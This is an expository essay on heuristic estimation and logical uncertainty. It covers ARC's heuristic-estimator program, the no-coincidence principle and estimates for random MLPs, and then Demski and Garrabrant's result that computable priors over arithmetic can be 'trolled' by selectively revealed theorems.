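The rule fails for cubes. It predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but a search finds none. If the rule were right, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution comes from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probability of a large solution falls from 1 to 0, as it did for consecutive primes, but the connection is much harder to find.

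The presumption of independence works for a similar equation. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solution in positive whole numbers, but the presumption implies that there are infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest solution, 95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4. Someone could have made the estimate in Euler's time, though Christiano and colleagues chose the example already knowing that the conjecture was false.

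They also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for judging the arguments. The figure also measures how often such arguments are available rather than how often they are right. Testing their accuracy would require predictions written down before anyone knew the answers.

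### What a heuristic estimator would do

A skilled mathematician knows which connections to look for and how much to change an estimate. Christiano and colleagues want to turn this skill into a definite procedure. They model it on the proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Without a valid proof, the program gives no information about whether the statement is true. A *heuristic estimator* would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and would always return a best guess. It would not look for arguments of its own. It should return 6,247 when given only the basic argument about twin primes, and 8,248 when also given the arguments about divisibility.

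Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such a program should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
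- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They did not know of any program with all six properties, and they stated the fourth and sixth only informally. Even a program with all six might not resolve the egg buyer's difficulty, because the properties do not determine whether A should fall or B should rise.

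Christiano and colleagues show that estimating each probability as the midpoint of its proved bounds, instead of assuming independence, can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose two claims are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. The probability of each of the four combinations of true and false is somewhere between 0 and 1, so the midpoint method gives each of them 1/2. The total is then 2, although exactly one combination is true. Independence gives each combination 1/4, for a total of 1.

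The hard part is combining a presumption of independence with partial knowledge of how things are related. Christiano and colleagues study this in circuits, which compute an output by passing inputs of 0 and 1 through simple gates. One of their circuits has three inputs, and its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Presuming independence at every gate gives each of the earlier gates a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, and the whole circuit a chance of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 0.47. But the two earlier gates share an input and tend to give the same output. The circuit outputs 1 for two of its eight possible input combinations, so the right answer is 0.25.

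An obvious remedy is to track some relations between quantities and assume that the rest are zero. *Cumulant propagation*, the best method Christiano and colleagues had found, does this by tracking averages, covariances (which measure how much two quantities vary together) and similar measures for larger groups of quantities. It has all the listed properties except respect for proofs.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the average. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z. If we assume it is zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. The average of a square can't be negative, so the assumption must be wrong.

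X and Z are both closely tied to Y, which is already a reason to expect them to be related. The maximum entropy distribution gives them a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. So presuming independence cannot just mean putting zero wherever information is missing. Maximum entropy gives a sensible value in this small example, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no fast way to find one when the missing information concerns larger groups of quantities.

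### True arguments that mislead

A true argument can make an estimate worse, even though a proof can never take a proof checker further from the truth. For twin primes, the first correction accounted for the fact that n and n + 2 are both odd or both even. It raised the estimate from 6,247 to 12,494 and more than doubled the error.

Christiano and colleagues do not expect any estimator to improve with every new argument. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either 1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that the first is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the estimate has moved in the wrong direction. Such errors tend to disappear as more arguments come in if the arguments are chosen at random, but they may persist if someone selects the arguments to mislead.

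One of their examples is an infinite series in which the term at position x is either plus or minus 1/x^(2/3), with no visible pattern in the signs. The plus and minus terms almost certainly cancel well enough for the sum to be finite. But the plus terms alone add up to infinity, so someone can push the estimate of the sum as high as they like by revealing only plus terms, or as low as they like by revealing only minus terms, without making a false claim. There is also a proof that selectively revealed theorems can mislead any computable prior.

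Hearing from both sides does not always help. Suppose each term in the sum is instead 2/x^(2/3) with probability 1/3 and −1/x^(2/3) with probability 2/3, so the average is still zero. If two debaters take turns revealing one term each, the one arguing for a high total has rarer but larger terms to choose from. Their size more than makes up for their rarity, so the estimate grows without limit even though the true sum is finite. Proving that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 does not solve the problem either, since Christiano and colleagues construct a case in which selected arguments can move the estimate back and forth between these bounds forever.

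People protect themselves against this by asking how someone chose the arguments. If a salesman presents the strongest case he can find and it is weak, that is evidence against the product. A heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, so it cannot do this. Christiano and colleagues accept that its estimates are unreliable when the arguments come from someone with an interest in the result. They hope the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities such as these infinite sums, but admit that if ordinary quantities have the same problem, the whole project is in doubt.

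### Errors that an estimator should not predict

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the center propose another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 through 120. The digits 0 to 9 average 4.5, so the default estimate for the sum of twenty digits is 90. The sixth decimal digit of the square root of 101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate to 90.5. For 102 the digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the total is 78.

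Before someone computes the first digit, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected to move up to 92, it should already have moved. Bayesians impose the same requirement on credences. Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

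The left side is the estimate that the estimator expects, given only the smaller set, to produce from the larger one. The right side is its present estimate. A stronger version also requires its errors to be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities. If they were correlated with another estimate, adding some multiple of that estimate would improve the result.

Someone can still skew the estimate by selecting arguments. Revealing only the digits for 101 and 104, which are 5 and 9, raises the estimate to 95, further from the true total of 78. The estimator had not predicted the increase, but it had no information about who was choosing the digits.

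A program could also satisfy the requirement without being any good at estimating, by recognising questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current estimate. And because the requirement concerns only the program's estimates of its own output, it does not determine what the program should return for even the simplest ordinary quantity.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that anyone could check from outside. Across a specified range of similar problems, the errors must average zero and must not be predictable from certain simple features of the problem. One of the two kinds of problem they tested it on was estimating the average product of several related random quantities. They proved that, for this kind, finding a suitable estimator of the simplest form is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logical puzzle, which computer scientists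 do not believe any fast program can do.

The other problem concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all such choices. Standard statistical regression gives an estimator with the desired property, but its estimate is negative for some tables of positive numbers, whose permanents must be positive. A more sensible estimator avoids negative values but lacks the property.

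The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* reports that the center rejected the outside test because of these results, and leaves open how to state the principle correctly.

### Whether every failure has an explanation

Treating independence as a revisable default makes sense only if we can find the arguments that would revise it. If a pattern in mathematics could hold for no reason, an estimate that assumed independence might be badly wrong, with no argument to correct it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a *no-coincidence principle*: whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

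*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes how Gowers applies this to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A large even number can be split into two numbers in so many ways that, if the primes behave as though they were scattered at random, at least one split should give two primes. If the conjecture were false, some even number would have no such split. That would be too great a coincidence to happen without a reason, and the reason would probably have shown up already in the numbers people have checked. Gowers concludes that we should believe the conjecture even without a proof.

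The history of Chebyshev's bias supports the principle. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The presumption of independence gives no reason to expect this. There is now a good heuristic explanation, but Christiano and colleagues (2022) believe that mathematicians took many decades to recognise it.

A principle that allows unlimited time for finding the reason behind a pattern is hard to refute, because an explanation might always be found later. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), offers a more demanding version for circuits, under which any surprising behavior can be explained by a short deductive argument.

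Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every possible output comes from exactly one input. Suppose such a circuit maps 30 bits to 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance that there are none is about 1 in e^1024, where e^1024 has more than 400 digits.

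Some circuits never turn an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten zeros, and for a good reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns those zeros into ones. The conjecture is that for every circuit with this property, there is a short written reason that a fast program can check. The program may make mistakes, but for 99% of random circuits it must reject every possible text.

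Without that allowance for mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every large logical puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. The Alignment Research Center suspects that its own weaker conjecture is true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the center might lose faith in its view that neural networks have explanations of this kind, and change the direction of its research.

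The principle also has to allow for small coincidences, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, gives a rule of thumb for this. Singling out one of about 1,000 possibilities takes 10 bits. If each possibility has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen for no reason, and the principle does not apply to these. It applies when such coincidences are much more common than expected by chance.

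### How far the formalisation has got

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more limited goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate the average output of a complicated program is to run it on random inputs and average the results. According to the principle, a suitable estimator that is given a short explanation of the program's structure could do at least as well in the same time by analysing how the program works. The center calls such an estimator "mechanistic" but has not formally defined the word, so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

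Roughly, the estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a program takes n bits as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A person would conclude that the average is probably close to 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, which is almost zero if n is large, because the results change the estimate only for those 100 inputs. If the program really does always return 1, the Alignment Research Center expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator must not use it until someone supplies it.

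This would be absurd as an account of what to believe. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had themselves said that 1,000 such results are much more convincing than a heuristic argument. The estimator is meant to isolate the reasoning that infers a thing's behaviour from its structure. A reasonable person would also learn from examples, and would need another method to combine the two.

The clearest success so far is a theorem about random neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a fixed function. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and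 works out, layer by layer, the averages, covariances and higher cumulants of the values inside the network, without running any input through it. Apart from some corrections, it sets the higher cumulants it does not track to zero.

For a network with n units in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs time proportional to at most n/ε². With 1,000 units per layer, their method may be up to about a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, when ε is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a more common function between layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of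 more than 100.

The presumption of independence suits these networks unusually well because their random weights are unlikely to contain hidden structure, so nobody has to point out connections to the method. Trained networks are harder because training builds connections into the weights. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which someone has to identify structure and pass it to an estimator. It describes finding good small examples as the next test, and continued failure to find them as a serious warning.

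Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If good explanations exist but are too hard to find, people will sometimes know that an independence estimate is wrong but have no argument with which to correct it.

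## Whether repeated logical updates settle down

When nostalgebraist wrote code to simulate repeated logical updates, the credences soon became extreme. The commenter who proposed starting from independence had expected more data to lead the reasoner to the truth. That is plausible for a single implication, but every claim has endlessly many, and a reasoner who keeps thinking will keep noticing them.

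### Chains of implications

Suppose each of n claims implies the next, but a reasoner starts by treating the claims as independent and giving each the same credence p. When the reasoner notices the implications, they rule out every combination in which a true claim comes just before a false one. Each remaining combination is a run of false claims followed by a run of true ones. There are n + 1 of these, including the cases where all the claims are false or all are true. With ten claims, 11 of the 1,024 combinations remain.

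A combination with j true claims originally had a credence of p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). Let Z be the sum of these numbers for j from 0 to n. The last claim is false only if all the claims are false, so:

credence in the last claim = 1 − (1 − p)^n / Z

With three claims at 0.7, the four remaining combinations of truth values had credences of 0.343, 0.147, 0.063 and 0.027, which add up to 0.58. The last claim's credence therefore ends up at 1 − 0.027/0.58, or about 0.95. nostalgebraist's code gave the same figure, and the formula also reproduces its results for five and ten claims.

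| Claims in the chain | First claim, starting at 0.7 | Last claim, starting at 0.7 | First claim, starting at 0.5 | Last claim, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.99988 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If p is 0.5, all the surviving combinations are equally likely, so the last claim has probability n/(n + 1) and the first has probability 1/(n + 1). As n grows, these slowly approach 1 and 0. If p is 0.7, each extra claim cuts the probability that the last one is false by more than half, while the probability of the first claim levels off at 4/7.

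Some of this confidence is reasonable. Each claim in a chain is at least as weak as the one before it, so the last should be the most probable. But how probable it becomes depends on how many steps the reasoner happens to consider. Suppose the egg buyer assigns credence 1/2 to "there are more than 100 eggs" and 1/2 to "there are more than 50". When the buyer notices that the first implies the second, these become 1/3 and 2/3. If the buyer also considers the 49 claims in between ("more than 99", "more than 98" and so on), each at 1/2, the two original credences become 1/52 and 51/52.

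The buyer has learned nothing about the crate. The 51 claims divide the possibilities into 52 cases: at most 50 eggs, each exact number from 51 to 100, and more than 100. Starting every claim at 1/2 makes these cases equally likely, so the buyer gives "more than 100 eggs" the same credence as "exactly 73 eggs".

The buyer ends up with the same credences whatever order the implications come in, as happens with any fixed, finite list of relations. But if there are infinitely many relations to notice, a reasoner never reaches a final set of credences this way. At every stage the reasoner has noticed only finitely many relations, and the credences depend on which ones. Two people who would each eventually notice every relation might still disagree at every stage.

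### Halving and doubling

Abram Demski, who studied logical uncertainty with Scott Garrabrant, examined a reasoner who starts by giving every sentence of a formal language a credence of 1/2 and treating all the sentences as independent. At first, even "x or y" is independent of x and y. The reasoner then runs a program that searches for proofs, and conditions on each relation the program finds.

Suppose the program proves that x entails y, where y is a fresh sentence, meaning one that no earlier proof has involved. The credence in y is still 1/2 whether or not x is true, so half of the credence in x is in combinations where y is false. The reasoner deletes that half and none of the credence against x, so the odds on x halve. If the program instead proves that a fresh sentence y entails x, the reasoner deletes half of the credence against x, and the odds on x double.

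A search can always find new sentences logically related to x, because for any y, x entails "x or y", and "x and y" entails x. A search that runs forever will therefore keep halving or doubling the odds on x, so the odds cannot settle at any positive number. If the credence in x converges, it converges to 0 or 1. If x has neither a proof nor a disproof, the order of the search determines which. A search that alternates between halving and doubling the odds moves the credence back and forth between 1/2 and 1/3 forever.

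The trouble arises partly because this reasoner learns the meaning of "or" in pieces. Let D be the sentence "x or y", and suppose x, y and D all start at 1/2. Learning that x entails D lowers the odds on x from 1:1 to 1:2. Learning that y entails D raises them to 2:3. Learning that D is false if x and y are both false brings them back to 1:1. Someone who learned the whole meaning of "or" at once would have no reason to change their credence in x.

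A better prior could therefore include the rules for "and", "or" and "not" from the start, since a program can use truth tables to check whether any combination of sentences built with these words is consistent. But many theorems of arithmetic do not follow from these rules, and the reasoner would still have to learn those one at a time.

### Repairs that fail

Demski thought the starting prior was too simple. As the reasoner sees more proofs about x, each new one ought to matter less. This suggests using a prior that can learn patterns. The best-known example is Ray Solomonoff's, which gives each sequence of 0s and 1s the probability that a universal computer would print it if given random coin tosses as its program. Sequences that a short program can produce are relatively probable. To apply this to logic, one numbers all the sentences of arithmetic and lets the nth digit record whether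 the nth sentence is true.

The next step would be to condition on the sequence respecting logic, but this would mean dividing by zero, because the sequences that respect logic have a total probability of zero. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) discusses the result behind this, which concerns Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A *consistent completion* labels every sentence true or false in a way that agrees with these axioms and never leads to a contradiction. No program has a positive chance of producing a consistent completion, even if it can toss coins. The paper also shows that the chance of getting the first n labels right shrinks to zero as n grows, at a rate that one can calculate in advance.

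A program that prints its coin tosses will almost certainly produce an infinite sequence that no program could produce without them. But a completion of arithmetic has too much structure for a program to produce by tossing coins.

The reasoner could still condition on theorems one by one, since any finite set of them has positive probability. The commenter expected this to lead to the truth "for the usual reasons", but the usual Bayesian convergence theorems allow exceptions whose total probability is zero under the reasoner's own prior. Under Solomonoff's prior, every sequence that respects arithmetic could be one of these exceptions, so the convergence theorems don't guarantee that the reasoner will reach the truth.

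Repeated updating can fail to converge. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about an endless sequence of digits. Either the digits in even places are all 0 and the others are set by coin tosses, or the digits in odd places are all 0 and the others are set by coin tosses. In fact, every digit is 0, so the claim that the even places contain only 0s is true. Reading the first digit lowers the credence in this claim from 1/2 to 1/3, and reading the second raises it back to 1/2. If the digits are read in order, the credence keeps alternating between these two values. If two odd places are read for every even one, the credence in this true claim tends towards 0.

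Another proposed repair was to give the machines a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a disproof of a sentence stops only if there is one, so a machine can use the oracle to check whether a disproof exists. It can then go through the sentences in order, labelling each one as logic requires and tossing a coin when logic allows either label. These machines produce consistent completions with positive probability, so conditioning on logic is well defined. But no ordinary program can compute the resulting probabilities, or even produce a series of estimates that converges to them.

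Demski describes other attempts in *The two update problem part 3*. One was to let each machine list true sentences in any order, instead of labelling every sentence in turn. Some machine will then list exactly the theorems of arithmetic. But a machine might list neither x nor "not x", so their probabilities could add up to less than 1. The prior would also learn badly, because a machine can avoid wrong predictions by skipping difficult sentences. A later idea was to label every sentence but allow a limited number of corrections. Demski left open whether a program could approximate the probabilities after conditioning this prior on logic.

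### Why every computable prior has the problem

Demski and Garrabrant found that the difficulty does not come from a poor choice of prior. They proved a theorem about any prior that meets three conditions:

- A program can calculate its credences.
- It obeys the laws of probability for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
- It gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic a credence of 0.

If a reasoner's credence in a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, someone can push it as close to 0 or to 1 as they like by showing the reasoner only true theorems. Demski calls such a reasoner *trollable* and informally names this result "all mathematicians are trollable". He writes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that the failure to converge is about as bad as it could be, because the troll can move the credence up and down any number of times.

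The proof depends on a fact about programs. A sentence is *refutable* if its negation is provable. Suppose we want a program that takes any sentence of arithmetic and always stops with a "yes" or "no". It must answer "yes" if the sentence is provable and "no" if it is refutable, but may give either answer if the sentence is neither. An ordinary search for proofs would not work, because it would run forever on a sentence that is neither. A comment under *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* points out that the program must stop even on these sentences, after another reader had assumed that separating provable sentences from refutable ones must be easy.

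No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable sentence of arithmetic and "no" to every refutable one. For any program that always stops, we can use Kurt Gödel's methods to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the program answers "no" to G. If the program answers "no", then G is true, and we can prove it in arithmetic by retracing the program's steps, so the answer should have been "yes". If the program answers "yes", then G is false, and we can refute it in the same way, so the answer should have been "no". Logicians therefore call the provable and refutable sentences *recursively inseparable*.

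Now write P(t given x) for the reasoner's credence in t given x. Suppose this were above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of every refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2 given x. We could then separate provable from refutable sentences by calculating each one's credence given x and comparing it with 1/2. Since no program can do this, there must be some theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2. (If the program can only approximate the credences, the limit is any number slightly above 1/2, which makes no practical difference.)

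Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. When the troll shows this to the reasoner, the reasoner deletes the combinations in which x is true and t is false. The credence against x loses nothing, and the credence in x keeps only the part where t is also true. So:

new odds on x = P(t given x) × old odds on x

The odds therefore fall by at least half. The new credences still meet all three conditions, so another theorem can halve the odds again. To raise the credence in x, the troll does the same to "not x".

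If the credence in x starts at 1/2 and each theorem changes the odds by exactly a factor of two, ten theorems against x bring the credence below 0.001. Twenty theorems in favour of x then bring it above 0.999. The troll can keep moving the credence back and forth forever if the reasoner never gives a credence of 0 or 1 to a sentence that arithmetic leaves undecided.

The theorem matters even if one doesn't care what a reasoner believes about sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. If x has a proof, the reasoner's credence in x will go to 1 when it sees the proof. But the theorem applies at every moment before that, so the reasoner could be almost certain that x is false the day before.

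A single update of this kind can be sensible. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. Demski points out that learning of this result, the Banach–Tarski paradox, may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The troll repeats this kind of inference with a series of unlikely-looking consequences.

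The troll also has to withhold t at first. If the reasoner treats t and x as independent, ruling out not-t removes the same proportion of the original credence for x and against it, so learning t restores the odds that x had before the troll mentioned "x implies t". A reasoner who discovered the implication by first proving t would therefore not be misled. But before revealing t, the troll can show the reasoner many other implications. Even if the reasoner eventually sees every theorem, their credences may never settle, because the troll can keep inserting misleading theorems between the others.

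The theorem would not apply to a prior that already gave every theorem a credence of 1, since nothing the troll showed would change it. Such priors exist, but no program can compute them, though Mercier and colleagues show that a formula of arithmetic can define some of them. No such formula can define a prior that also gives a credence of 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, because that would contradict Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths.

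### Trusting whatever is provable

Before finding this theorem, Demski had hoped to treat proofs as ordinary evidence. In many earlier proposals, a reasoner could accept a sentence either by conditioning on it or by adding it to the axioms and recalculating the probabilities, and the two methods gave different results. Demski discusses this mismatch in *The two update problem part 1*, along with a puzzle from Paul Christiano that shows why it matters.

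In Christiano's puzzle, two reasoners want to know whether every whole number has a certain property. Every number does, but their axioms can't prove this general claim. Each reasoner has a machine that checks one number at a time and takes longer for larger numbers. One has already used a powerful computer to prove that many small numbers have the property, so that reasoner learns nothing when the machine confirms those cases and has to wait for the slower ones. The other has proved nothing, so every quick confirmation is new evidence for the general claim. The reasoner with less computing power may become confident sooner, unless proving a case supports the general claim as much as seeing the machine confirm it.

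Demski's *Naturalistic logical updates* adds a second motive, based on a bet devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A very reliable being has calculated the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, the being will give you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 had the digit been 0. If you are unsure about the digit, agreeing to pay looks good, because the average gain is $4,950. Once you know that the digit is 0, paying seems only to lose you $100. Someone who gets better at arithmetic would therefore abandon plans they once endorsed. Demski concluded that we should judge such plans using a prior that doesn't incorporate logical knowledge, and that later changes in credence should also be good as judged by that prior. Conditioning seemed to be the way to achieve that.

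He therefore proposed conditioning on "x is provable" instead of on x. A proof by someone else's computer would then count as much as a proof by one's own. This works only if the reasoner trusts that provable sentences are true, and Peano arithmetic does not include that principle. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if x is provable, then x" only if it can already prove x (explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*).

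The missing principle, "if x is provable, then x", has to be added from outside. The system GL contains the general laws of provability that Peano arithmetic can prove about itself, and the larger system GLS consists of everything that follows from GL and this principle for every x. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) points out that GLS lacks GL's rule that if something is a theorem, then so is the claim that it is provable. For example, GLS implies that Peano arithmetic proves no contradiction. With the rule, GLS would also imply that Peano arithmetic can prove this fact, and therefore that Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction.

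A prior is *GLS-coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability and gives a credence of 1 to everything in GLS. A program can meet this standard because it can check mechanically whether a sentence belongs to GLS. Demski constructed such a prior by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one unless it conflicts, under GLS, with those already kept. The credence in x is the chance that this process eventually keeps x. Conditioning on "x is provable" makes x certain, as he wanted, but he said he had not shown that the credences converge.

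Repeated logical updates need not settle down, because a similar argument shows that GLS-coherent reasoners are trollable too. The troll now targets the claim that x is *irrefutable*, meaning that Peano arithmetic does not prove "not x". For any theorem t, the troll can truthfully report that "x implies t" is provable. If x is refutable, this report is certain to be true, because a refuted sentence provably implies every sentence. The report therefore multiplies the odds that x is irrefutable by the credence that "x implies t" is provable, given that x is irrefutable.

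For some theorem t, this multiplier is at most 1/2. Suppose it were above 1/2 for every theorem, and let s be a refutable sentence. Then "not s" is a theorem, so given that x is irrefutable, the reasoner's credence that "x implies not s" is provable would be above 1/2. Given the same condition, its credence that "x implies s" is provable would be below 1/2, because proofs of both implications would refute x. Comparing these credences with 1/2 would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

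The troll can thus halve the odds that x is irrefutable as often as they like. A GLS-coherent reasoner is sure that if x is refutable, it is false, so their credence in x can never exceed their credence that x is irrefutable. Repeated halving therefore drives both credences toward 0. To raise the credence in x instead, the troll can repeatedly halve the odds that "not x" is irrefutable.

GLS-coherence offers a little protection. The troll can lower the credence in x only if the reasoner gives some credence to x being refutable, and raise it only if the reasoner gives some credence to x being provable, so a reasoner who is certain that x is neither cannot be moved this way. But Demski argues that some undecidable sentences must remain open to manipulation in both directions forever. Otherwise, we could separate provable from refutable sentences by waiting for the reasoner to rule out one possibility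 or the other.

Demski later decided that he had given conditioning too much importance. People can trust their future judgement without being able to predict how they will respond to a proof, so they could endorse a change of credence even if it didn't follow from their present prior.

### Misleading oneself

Few people have an opponent who chooses theorems to confuse them, and Demski was more concerned that mathematicians might troll themselves, since they also have to choose which proofs to look at next. nostalgebraist shared this worry and pointed out that even a fair order can contain unlucky runs of proofs that all push a credence the same way.

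The reasoner who starts every sentence at 1/2 can become nearly certain of x, or of its negation, by luck. Suppose each proof about x involves a fresh sentence and is equally likely to halve or double the odds of x. After 100 proofs, there is a 37% chance that the number of halvings and the number of doublings differ by at least ten, which puts the credence in x below 0.001 or above 0.999. If the proofs continue forever, the credence is certain to come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

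A one-sided search is worse than bad luck. Someone who tests a conjecture x by working out its consequences will tend to find more sentences that follow from x than sentences that imply it. If 60 of the 100 proofs are of consequences and 40 are of sentences that imply x, the odds on x fall by a factor of about a million, even though no consequence has been found false and the split may reflect only what the person was curious about.

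Evidence about the world may not correct this. Suppose x is a true claim about politics, and each month's news doubles the odds on it. If the reasoner also notices two new consequences of x each month, and each one halves the odds, then the odds fall by half every month overall and the credence in x goes to 0. nostalgebraist suspected that whether a reasoner reaches the truth could depend on how the logical and empirical updates are mixed, and in this example it does.

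Conditioning can steadily lower a credence, even though Bayesians should not be able to predict which way their credences will move. This can happen because the reasoner gives some credence to a result that cannot occur. If x and y are treated as independent and both start at 1/2, the material conditional "if x, then y" has a credence of 3/4. Learning that it is true lowers the credence in x to 1/3, and learning that it is false raises it to 1. The average, weighted by how likely each result seems, is 1/2, so the reasoner expects no change overall. But if x entails y, no correct proof could show that x is true and y is false, so a search for theorems will never produce the rise to 1 that the reasoner's average includes.

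The commenter replied to nostalgebraist that selected evidence can fool anyone who takes it for a fair sample. If someone tosses a coin ten times and reveals only the heads, an observer who doesn't know that the tails were left out will conclude that the coin is biased. The commenter suggested giving some credence to the possibility that the evidence comes from an adversary. Sam Eisenstat had already found a prior that avoids trolling because it models how proofs arrive. nostalgebraist's worry about unlucky runs still applies to a reasoner who conditions on theorems without such a model.

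Demski still saw some hope of limiting the damage. A troll has to find theorems that the reasoner considers unlikely given x. It can always find one eventually by going through a list of theorems and calculating the reasoner's credence in each, but this may take far more computing power than the reasoner uses. If there were a prior that only a more powerful opponent could troll, reasoners could protect themselves from their own searches by spending more computing power on assessing theorems than on finding them. Demski thought such a prior was unlikely to exist, but he had not ruled it out.

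## Building the source of proofs into the prior

A reasoner who is misled by a troll arguably makes the ordinary mistake of ignoring how the troll chose the theorems. In the commenter's example, an adversary reveals only the heads among ten coin tosses, and ignoring that selection can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and the adversary reveals six heads. For an observer who thinks the adversary chose which tosses to reveal without regard to the results, the six heads are 34 times as probable if the coin is biased. A second observer knows that the adversary hides tails, and can infer that the other four tosses were tails. Six heads and four tails are 18 times as probable if the coin is fair, so the second observer should draw the opposite conclusion from the same revealed tosses.

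*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* has a similar example. A clever arguer who is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond says only true things but chooses which ones to mention.

The commenter's remedy, allowing for an adversary from the start, works well for coins. Suppose an observer is sure that the coin is the biased one, but thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is hiding the tails. The coin favors heads, but it should still land tails about once in ten tosses. After the observer sees 50 heads and no tails, someone hiding tails is about twice as probable as nobody hiding them. After 100 heads and no tails, it is about 380 times as probable.

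### A troll that anyone could predict

Demski found that the same approach does not work for theorems, even against a troll with no cunning. The approach would rely on the reasoner predicting which theorem the troll will show next, so that seeing it is no surprise and hardly changes any credences.

The troll in the earlier proof searched for theorems that the reasoner thought unlikely given x. The new troll simply goes through the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, t₁, t₂ and so on, and reports that x implies t₁, that x implies t₂, and so on. None of these reports removes any of the credence against x. After n reports:

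new odds on x = P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ given x) × old odds on x

The multiplier shrinks as n grows. If it levelled off above zero, the reasoner would give positive credence to all the theorems being true together. A program could then pick truth values at random according to the reasoner's credences and have a positive chance of labelling every sentence consistently with arithmetic. No program has such a chance, so the multiplier must go to zero, and therefore so must the credence in x.

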